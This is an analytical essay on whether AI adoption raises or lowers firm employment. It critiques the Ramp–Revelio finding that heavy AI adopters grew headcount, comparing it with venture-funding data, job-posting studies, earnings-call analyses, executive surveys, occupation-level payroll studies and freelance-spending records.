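*Technifying Ventures* (Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much funding matters. Using US Census data, the paper pairs each venture-backed firm with one that had no venture capital. The two had the same age, industry, size class and use of advanced technology, and similar employment before the funding. Over the next ten years, the venture-backed firms had 42 to 49 percent more employees on average. When the paper pairs firms that adopted AI or robotics with firms that didn't, the difference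 is 4 to 7 percent.

Their ten-year average covers a much longer period than the Ramp–Revelio study. In a separate regression, however, employment was already about 30 percent higher in the calendar year of a firm's first venture funding than in earlier years. These figures probably overstate the effect of the funding, because investors choose firms they expect to grow. Still, crediting the growth to AI would be a mistake whether the funding or the firm's promise caused it. The data also end in 2022, so they cover almost no use of generative AI.

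The timing of hiring around individual funding rounds fits the funding explanation less well. According to Revelio Labs' *Startups Are Hiring Less and Raising More* (2025), hiring at US tech startups picks up in the months before a Series A announcement (usually a startup's first large round of venture capital) as well as after it. If firms bought AI when they announced their funding, they would already be hiring faster by then, and their employment path would not start flat. The explanation works better if they bought AI somewhat earlier, for instance when the deal became certain.

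Startups' hiring after a funding round is similar in scale to the 20.7 percent gap. Carta, which makes software for managing company ownership, used its records for *Is AI taking out engineering jobs?*. The median AI startup that raised a Series A in 2024 had since hired 9 people, and the median startup outside AI had hired 12. Revelio Labs puts the median Series A startup at 44 employees that year, so these hires would be roughly 20 to 27 percent of staff, before subtracting departures. Heavy adopters are smaller than that on average, so many were probably at an earlier stage. But for ordinary post-funding growth to produce the whole gap, it would have to follow adoption at most heavy adopters.

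### Funding and hiring since ChatGPT

Startups also hire less after raising money than they used to. Revelio Labs found that hiring rates after a Series A were several percentage points lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020 to 2022, while Series A rounds grew from about $160,000 per existing employee in 2020 to more than $320,000 in 2025. Carta's *Is AI Taking Startup Jobs What the Data Actually Shows* describes a similar change, in which startup hiring fell along with funding but did not recover when funding rose a little in 2024.

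It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and investors began to reward startups for spending less. Carta says the decline in hiring began before ChatGPT, though it thinks AI's influence has become harder to deny.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate AI's effect. They followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, again using headcounts from Revelio Labs. For each startup, they estimated how much of the work its staff did just before ChatGPT's release could be done by generative AI. They compared startups in the same industry and state. Employment fell by 7.5 percent at a startup whose tasks were all exposed to AI, relative to one with no exposed tasks, or by about 2.4 percent at the average exposure of 31 percent. However, the more exposed startups' probability of raising venture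 capital rose by 21 percent relative to its earlier average.

So startups can now raise money and shrink, which counts somewhat against the funding explanation. But Gupta and colleagues compared startups that do different kinds of work and did not measure how many people a startup hired after a funding round. Revelio Labs' figures suggest that funding still leads to hiring, but less than it used to. If so, funding should explain less of the growth among firms that adopted AI in 2024 and 2025 than among 2023 adopters, which supply the largest monthly estimates.

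### Lining firms up by funding date

Kharazian and colleagues could first check whether venture funding explains the growth, because their data already identify venture-backed firms. About two thirds of adopters have no venture capital. If the heavy adopters among them also increased employment by about 10 percent, venture rounds could not be the main reason. If only venture-backed heavy adopters grew, the funding explanation would become much more likely, although such firms might also be better at using AI.

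Adding venture backing as a control to the existing analysis would be of limited help because it ignores when startups raise money. One venture-backed startup may have raised its money last month, while another will raise it next year. The comparison needs the dates of the funding rounds, which the commercial databases PitchBook and Crunchbase record. Gupta and colleagues matched 70 to 75 percent of the startups in those databases to Revelio's headcounts, so the data can be joined.

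With funding dates, the authors could track firms' growth from the date of a funding round instead of the date they first bought AI. For example, among startups that raised a Series A in early 2024, they could compare those that started paying for AI within three months with those that waited at least a year. Both groups would have received new money at about the same time, so the early buyers should grow faster if AI drives the growth, and at about the same pace as the others if the money does. It would also help to know how many heavy adopters had raised money in the six months before adoption. If only one in ten had, the funding explanation would be much weaker.

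This test should use only funding rounds that came before the AI purchase. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI may help a startup raise its next round, so adjusting for later rounds could remove part of AI's effect. Early buyers may also be better managed than firms that wait, so even a clear difference would not be conclusive.

A firm might also fund its expansion by winning a large customer or taking out a loan, and a database of venture capital rounds would include neither. Ramp's records allow a rough check. If a firm's spending on laptops, recruiters and office space jumps in the same month as its AI spending, it was probably expanding already. Such a jump would also help address Steele and Cruz's doubt that so small an AI bill could lead to so many jobs, since the AI would be a small part of a much larger expansion budget.

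### Whether these firms once would have hired more

Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, objects that fast-growing firms have always hired people. He wants to know whether they now hire as many as they would have three years ago. A company growing by 40 percent might add 30 employees today when it would once have added 300. He considers the research "basically meaningless" without that comparison.

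The study's design addresses more of this concern than Roetzer acknowledges. If buying AI led a firm to add 30 people instead of 300, its headcount would grow more slowly than at similar firms that hadn't yet bought AI, and the estimated effect would be negative. The estimate is positive, so if the comparison firms are a fair guide to what would have happened without AI, heavy adopters hired more because of it, regardless of how many people they might have hired in 2021.

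Roetzer is right about changes that affect both groups. Suppose heavy adopters used to add ten people a year and their comparison firms five, and investors now want every startup to stay small because AI exists. If each firm hires four fewer people, heavy adopters add six and comparison firms add one. The difference is still five, so the study would find the same gain even though every firm hired less. Data from Revelio Labs and Carta show lower hiring after funding rounds, which is consistent with such a shift, whether AI or more expensive capital caused it.

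The study also has no sales data, so it can't show whether heavy adopters need fewer employees for a given amount of business, though they may well. A firm that doubles its sales and adds 20 percent more staff has far fewer employees per dollar of sales, but it has still created jobs. Roetzer's comparison with the past is about staffing relative to sales, while the study measures only the number of jobs.

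### Growth taken from competitors

Even if AI caused the heavy adopters' growth, other firms may have lost jobs as a result. A reader of the Ramp newsletter suggested that adopters might be growing through a competitive advantage that would disappear once every firm had AI. Kharazian replied that this was possible and "to some extent likely", with AI users taking a share of employment from other firms, but added that the finding would still surprise people who expect AI users to hire less.

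In a hypothetical market, two design agencies have 50 employees each. One buys AI and takes enough business from the other to grow to 55 employees, while its rival shrinks to 45. The market still has 100 jobs, but a study that used the rival as its comparison firm would estimate a gain of ln(55/50) − ln(45/50) = 0.201 log points, or 22 percent. The adopter grew by only 10 percent, and the rest of the estimated gain comes from the rival's loss.

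Most comparison firms in the Ramp–Revelio study probably don't compete directly with the adopters they are compared with, so this doubling should be rare. The larger problem is that job gains at adopters may not increase the total number of jobs. If the agency's rival were outside the sample, the study would correctly estimate a gain of about 10 percent for the adopter, but the market would still have gained no jobs. The total could even fall if the adopter needs fewer people than its rival did to serve the same customers. Raymond and Dillon give the same warning about their own estimates.

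Even if heavy adopters took no jobs from competitors, their gains might not amount to a net increase in employment. Heavy adopters had about 44,000 employees before adoption, and 10.2 percent of that is roughly 4,500 jobs. Light adopters had about 768,000, so their statistically insignificant estimate of −0.6 percent would mean about 4,600 jobs lost, canceling the whole gain. The 95 percent range for light adopters runs from about 28,000 jobs lost to 20,000 gained. These totals are rough because the estimates are averages across firms, and large firms may respond differently from small ones. But they show that the headline result concerns a small part of the workforce. The never-adopters in the sample employ about 1.65 million people, so losing less than 0.3 percent of their jobs to heavy adopters would also cancel the gain.

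To find the effect on total employment, economists have to count jobs across whole markets, including those at new firms and at firms that close. Gupta and colleagues did this for startups, grouped by industry and state. After ChatGPT, the markets more exposed to AI had 6 percent more new startups, but the average startup was 4 percent smaller, and total startup employment hardly changed. In *Prompted to Start*, by contrast, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found 20 percent more startup formation in the more exposed industries, and enough jobs at the new firms to raise employment in the industry as a whole. Both studies measure exposure to AI instead of purchases, so neither shows how heavy spenders affected their competitors. Ramp could test this more directly by checking whether never-adopters grew more slowly in the industries and cities where more of their competitors had become heavy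 adopters.

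## Comparing the result with other data on AI adoption and hiring

Other studies of firms that adopt AI mostly find either almost no change in hiring or a decline. None of the studies below combines data on a firm's AI spending with its headcount, so none can repeat the comparison between heavy and light adopters. Several follow firms from the date they adopted AI, which makes it possible to check for a delay in job growth, and a few measure how deeply a firm uses AI. Most cover much larger firms than the heavy adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study, which averaged 27 employees.

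### Does employment change with a delay?

Liu and Webber (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, tested timing most directly in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*. They used online job advertisements from September 2023 to November 2025 to estimate the link between AI adoption and new postings 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later. For their firm-level estimates, which cover about 1.05 million firms, they measured adoption by the share of a firm's own postings that asked for AI or machine learning experience.

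That share averaged 1.6 percent across all firms and 2.5 percent at large firms (those with at least 300 postings over the period). The table shows the coefficients multiplied by these averages, which gives the number of extra postings associated with a typical amount of AI hiring.

| Months later | All firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13% | +0.53% |
| 3 | +0.09% | +0.39% |
| 6 | +0.04% | +0.18% |
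| 12 | 0.00% | +0.04% |

The effects are tiny, and their timing is the reverse of the Ramp–Revelio pattern. If extra postings led to extra hires, the headcount gap would widen in the first few months and then level off. In the Ramp–Revelio study, the gap for heavy adopters hardly changed for three months and was still widening two years later.

The fading link may reflect hiring drives rather than AI. A firm in the middle of a hiring drive is more likely to advertise an AI job, and more likely to advertise other jobs the next month, but a year later the drive is over. Liu and Webber think the link probably reflects the type of firm that invests in AI, and they treat the result as a precise zero. One rival explanation for the growth at heavy adopters is that firms took up AI during an expansion they had already begun, which would produce the same pattern.

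Liu and Webber also used Census Bureau survey answers on AI use, but only as averages for 72 industries, and the resulting estimates are too imprecise to show a delay. At 12 months, an industry where 10 percent of firms used AI had about 5 percent more job postings than one with no AI use, with a 95 percent range from roughly −2 to +12 percent.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) also found a delayed effect, but it was a fall in junior employment. Its method is the closest to the Ramp–Revelio study's. It used headcounts from Revelio Labs, followed firms from adoption with the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, and counted the same two seniority levels as junior. In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopting firms starts to fall relative to other firms about two quarters after adoption, and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters. Senior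 employment shows no comparable fall. By contrast, entry-level headcount at the heavy adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study averaged 12.0 percent higher than at the comparison firms.

The two studies measure adoption very differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 198.8 million US job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000. From these, a language model picked out 131,845 postings for someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. A firm's adoption date is the date of its first posting for such an "integrator". By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample had adopted AI, and they averaged 546 employees. A firm of 27 people that buys everyone a chatbot subscription would rarely advertise for an integrator, so most of Ramp's heavy adopters would probably count as non-adopters in this study.

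Firm size may explain much of the disagreement between the Ramp–Revelio study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's. The light adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study, which averaged 193 employees, showed no detectable gain in entry-level jobs either. The two studies therefore differ mainly on small firms that spend a lot on AI per employee, which Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure hardly covers.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's two-quarter delay is also hard to interpret. They measure it from when a firm advertises for an integrator, before it has hired that person. As they point out, the firm may have started using AI before the posting or well after it.

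Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared, in calendar time, all firms that ever adopted AI with those that never did. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Most of these firms had not yet posted an integrator job when the fall began, and more than a third still hadn't by mid-2024. The decline measured from each firm's own posting starts only after that posting and takes eight quarters to reach 8 percent, so it can't account for such a large early drop. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to automate the work. Alternatively, the firms most interested in AI may have been cutting back for other reasons, although a separate test found no sign that adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates.

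Slower hiring accounts for most of the decline. After the start of 2023, adopting firms hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms. The paper describes this as a reduction of about 80 percent, but it calculates that figure from an average of 5.06 hires, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so their reduction is closer to 25 percent.

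Among listed companies, the slowdown began with no visible delay. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to find statements in earnings calls that a company was using or investing in AI. They dated adoption to the second of two consecutive quarters with such statements. They then matched 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that never adopted but had similar size, finances and earlier growth.

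Before adoption, annual employment growth was about the same in both groups. In every quarter from adoption to three years later, it was 0.55 to 1.14 percentage points lower at adopters. Growing about one point a year more slowly would leave a company roughly 3 percent smaller after three years than it would otherwise have been. The gap was already at least half a point in the adoption quarter, so there was no initial half-year without a difference. But a company may use AI for some time before its managers mention it to investors, in which case an earlier delay would not appear in these data.

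Rice and Guerrini emphasize a change after ChatGPT. Adopters' employment growth was 0.3 points a year lower before late 2022, which is not statistically significant, and a significant 0.7 points a year lower from then on. But the difference between the two periods is only about 0.35 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if the estimates are independent. These figures are too noisy to show whether generative AI made adopters cut back more.

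### Does it vary with how much AI a firm uses?

The most relevant evidence on depth of use points the opposite way from the Ramp–Revelio study. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau data to distinguish between AI use in a firm's business functions, investment in AI for its operations, and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. Use in business functions and investment were associated with declines in employment, but workers' use was not once the analysis accounted for the other two. Only 2 percent of firms reduced employment because of AI.

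In the Census data, building AI into a firm's work was associated with fewer jobs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI leads to job growth once a firm moves beyond simple chat subscriptions and uses AI in this way. Neither result shows whether the AI use or the change in jobs came first. A firm under pressure to cut costs may put AI into its customer service department, and a startup with new funding may buy AI while it hires.

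Rice and Guerrini offer a weaker hint in the same direction. In a simpler version of their analysis, adopters' employment growth was 1.4 points lower. When they kept only the statements that the language model classified most confidently as real AI use, the slowdown grew to 2.7 points. They plausibly attribute the difference to fewer classification errors, but companies that describe AI projects more concretely may also use more AI. The stricter version has only 633 pairs of companies, about half as many as the simpler one.

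Liu and Webber's measure varies with the amount of AI hiring, but their model assumes that each extra percentage point of AI postings has the same effect, so it can't show whether there is a threshold.

Because heavy adopters are so small, differences by firm size matter as much as differences by use. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. Larger companies expected more cuts to routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected more growth in technical jobs. That fits growth at small technology firms, but it is less clear that small size alone is enough. Among Rice and Guerrini's listed companies, the smallest third by assets had 0.7 points lower employment growth after adoption, which gives no sign of a gain, although the difference was not statistically significant.

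Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives reported larger productivity gains than appeared in their companies' revenue, probably because the revenue comes later. This is some evidence that the benefits of AI are delayed. A delay in revenue would help explain late hiring if firms wait for sales before adding staff, but the survey doesn't show that they do.

### What executives report

Executives would probably know if AI had led their firms to expand. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The average reported effect in the US was −0.09 percent.

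The survey covered three years in a single question, so it can't date an effect to within six months. It also recorded whether a firm used AI, but not how intensively. It still allows a rough check on how common large gains are. In the US, 89 percent of executives reported no effect, and slightly more of the rest reported reductions than increases, so perhaps 5 percent reported any increase. Heavy adopters make up about 8 percent of the firms in the Ramp–Revelio sample. Yotzov and colleagues counted every effect above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If 8 percent of US firms had gained 7.5 percent, those firms alone would have raised the national average by 0.6 percentage points.

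Two things could explain the difference without contradicting the Ramp–Revelio result. Ramp's customers probably buy more AI than most firms, so heavy adopters may be much rarer in the whole economy. Executives may also not attribute new hiring to AI. An executive whose firm used a coding agent to finish a product early, and then hired five people to sell it, could reasonably answer that AI had no effect on employment.

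Executives expected more change over the following three years, mostly job reductions. On average, they forecast a 0.7 percent reduction in employment across the four countries and 1.2 percent in the US. In the UK, the expected reduction grew from 0.8 percent in early 2025 to 1.4 percent about nine months later. UK executives who expected cuts thought reduced hiring would account for about two thirds of them. Larger UK firms expected bigger reductions, while firms that had grown quickly in 2025 expected smaller ones. US employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

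AI-related layoffs remain uncommon. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, 4 percent of service firms in the bank's August 2026 regional surveys had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. No manufacturers had. If firms mostly adjust by hiring less, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found, layoff figures will understate the decline.

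### Why studies of occupations can disagree with studies of firms

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from comparing occupations instead of firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, updated their study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. In June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier.

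The 19 percent shortfall is relative. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. A little over half of the shortfall comes from the decline in the exposed occupations and the rest from growth in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

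These results are compatible with the growth at heavy adopters. In a hypothetical economy, 10,000 juniors work in exposed occupations, 500 of them at firms that spend heavily on AI.

| | Juniors at the start | Juniors later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy adopters | 500 | 560 | +12% |
| All other firms | 9,500 | 8,360 | −12% |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,920 | −11% |

The adopters hired 60 more juniors, while junior employment as a whole fell by 1,080. A study of firms would find that junior employment at adopters grew by 27 percent relative to other firms (1.12 / 0.88 = 1.27), while a study of the occupations would find an 11 percent decline. The adopters would have had to more than triple their junior staff to prevent that decline on their own.

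The Ramp–Revelio study's 12.0 percent figure for juniors is relative to firms that had not yet adopted AI, so adopters may not have added juniors in absolute terms. If the not-yet adopters had cut their junior staff by 12 percent, adopters with a 12 percent advantage would have ended up at 0.88 × 1.12 = 0.986 of their starting level, a cut of about 1.4 percent.

The two kinds of study also cover different groups of workers. The Ramp–Revelio study's entry-level group includes low-seniority jobs of every kind, filled by people of any age. If a firm went from six junior programmers to five, and from four other junior employees to seven, its entry-level headcount would rise by 20 percent even though its number of junior programmers fell by 17 percent. This difference in coverage may account for some of the gap in results, but engineering headcount across all levels also rose by 7.3 percent at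 heavy adopters.

An exposure score measures what AI could do in a job, which can differ greatly from what employees use it for. Kharazian and colleagues cite an index that Massenkoff and McCrory built from actual use of Anthropic's model Claude. AI could in theory help with 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, but meaningful use appeared in only 33 percent.

Jobs in exposed occupations may also be disappearing for reasons unrelated to whether an employer buys AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same decline among young workers, but no link between changes at a firm and whether it encouraged staff to use AI. The Ramp–Revelio study can't rule out such a decline, because its comparison removes any change that affects adopters and other firms equally.

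The payroll data also contain few firms like the heavy adopters. The lab's monthly version follows 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for five years, so it excludes new startups. These firms had an average of about 184 employees in November 2022, close to the figure for light adopters. This difference in firms probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers remained when they included firms that enter or leave the data.

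Their study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. Those estimates matter most here because they are meant to distinguish between a shift away from young workers in exposed jobs and a general hiring slowdown at their employers.

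Some evidence suggests that AI contributed to the declines in employment, which are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist with their work. Heavy adopters might have grown because their staff used AI to assist them, but payment records don't show how staff used the AI a firm bought.

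### Freelance work that headcount leaves out

Ramp's payment records have also shown firms replacing labor with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), whose author also co-wrote the later jobs paper, studied firms that bought freelance work on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

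Firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their freelance spending the most and increased their AI spending the most. Among them, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about $0.03 more in AI spending. In the next group the figure was $0.30, although that estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens describes the saving as 20 to 25 times the cost of the AI, but at $0.03 per dollar it would be about 33 times.

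Part of this shift would probably have happened without AI. Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. Some would have been in the top group because of a large project that quarter, and their freelance share would have fallen once the project ended. The paper also reports that the top group's share had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it may already have been declining before ChatGPT came out.

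Headcount does not include this kind of replacement because freelancers are not employees. Suppose a firm of 27 people cuts its freelance spending from $5,000 to $1,000 a month and pays $120 more for AI. Its headcount is still 27, although freelancers have lost $4,000 of work a month.

The opposite error is also possible. If the firm hires one of its freelancers, its headcount rises by 3.7 percent even though the same person may be doing the same work. A startup that has just raised money might well do this. Ramp could check by adding freelance spending to the Ramp–Revelio analysis. If that spending fell at heavy adopters as their headcount rose, some of the growth would reflect workers moving from contract work to employment. The effect is probably small for the average firm, since freelance marketplaces accounted for less than 1 percent of spending even before ChatGPT.

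### The studies side by side

| Study | Measure of adoption | Delay found | Variation with use | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI vendors | Slow for about three months, then faster growth | Gain at heavy adopters, none detected at light ones | More jobs |
| Liu and Webber | Share of a firm's job postings that ask for AI skills | None; the link is strongest after one month and gone after 12 | Model assumes a proportional effect | Close to zero |
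| Hosseini and Lichtinger | First job posting for an AI integrator | About two quarters | Not measured | Fewer junior jobs, no comparable fall in senior ones |
| Rice and Guerrini | AI use described in two consecutive earnings calls | None; growth is lower from the adoption quarter | Larger slowdown with stricter classification | Slower job growth |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' answers on whether their firm uses AI | Not measured; executives expect larger effects in the next three years | Not measured | About zero so far, small cuts expected |
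| Stevens | Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic | Not measured from each firm's adoption | Largest cuts at firms that relied most on freelancers | Less freelance spending |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure of occupations, with no data on which firms adopted | No adoption date; the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in a year | Declines where AI mostly automates tasks | Fewer young workers in exposed jobs |
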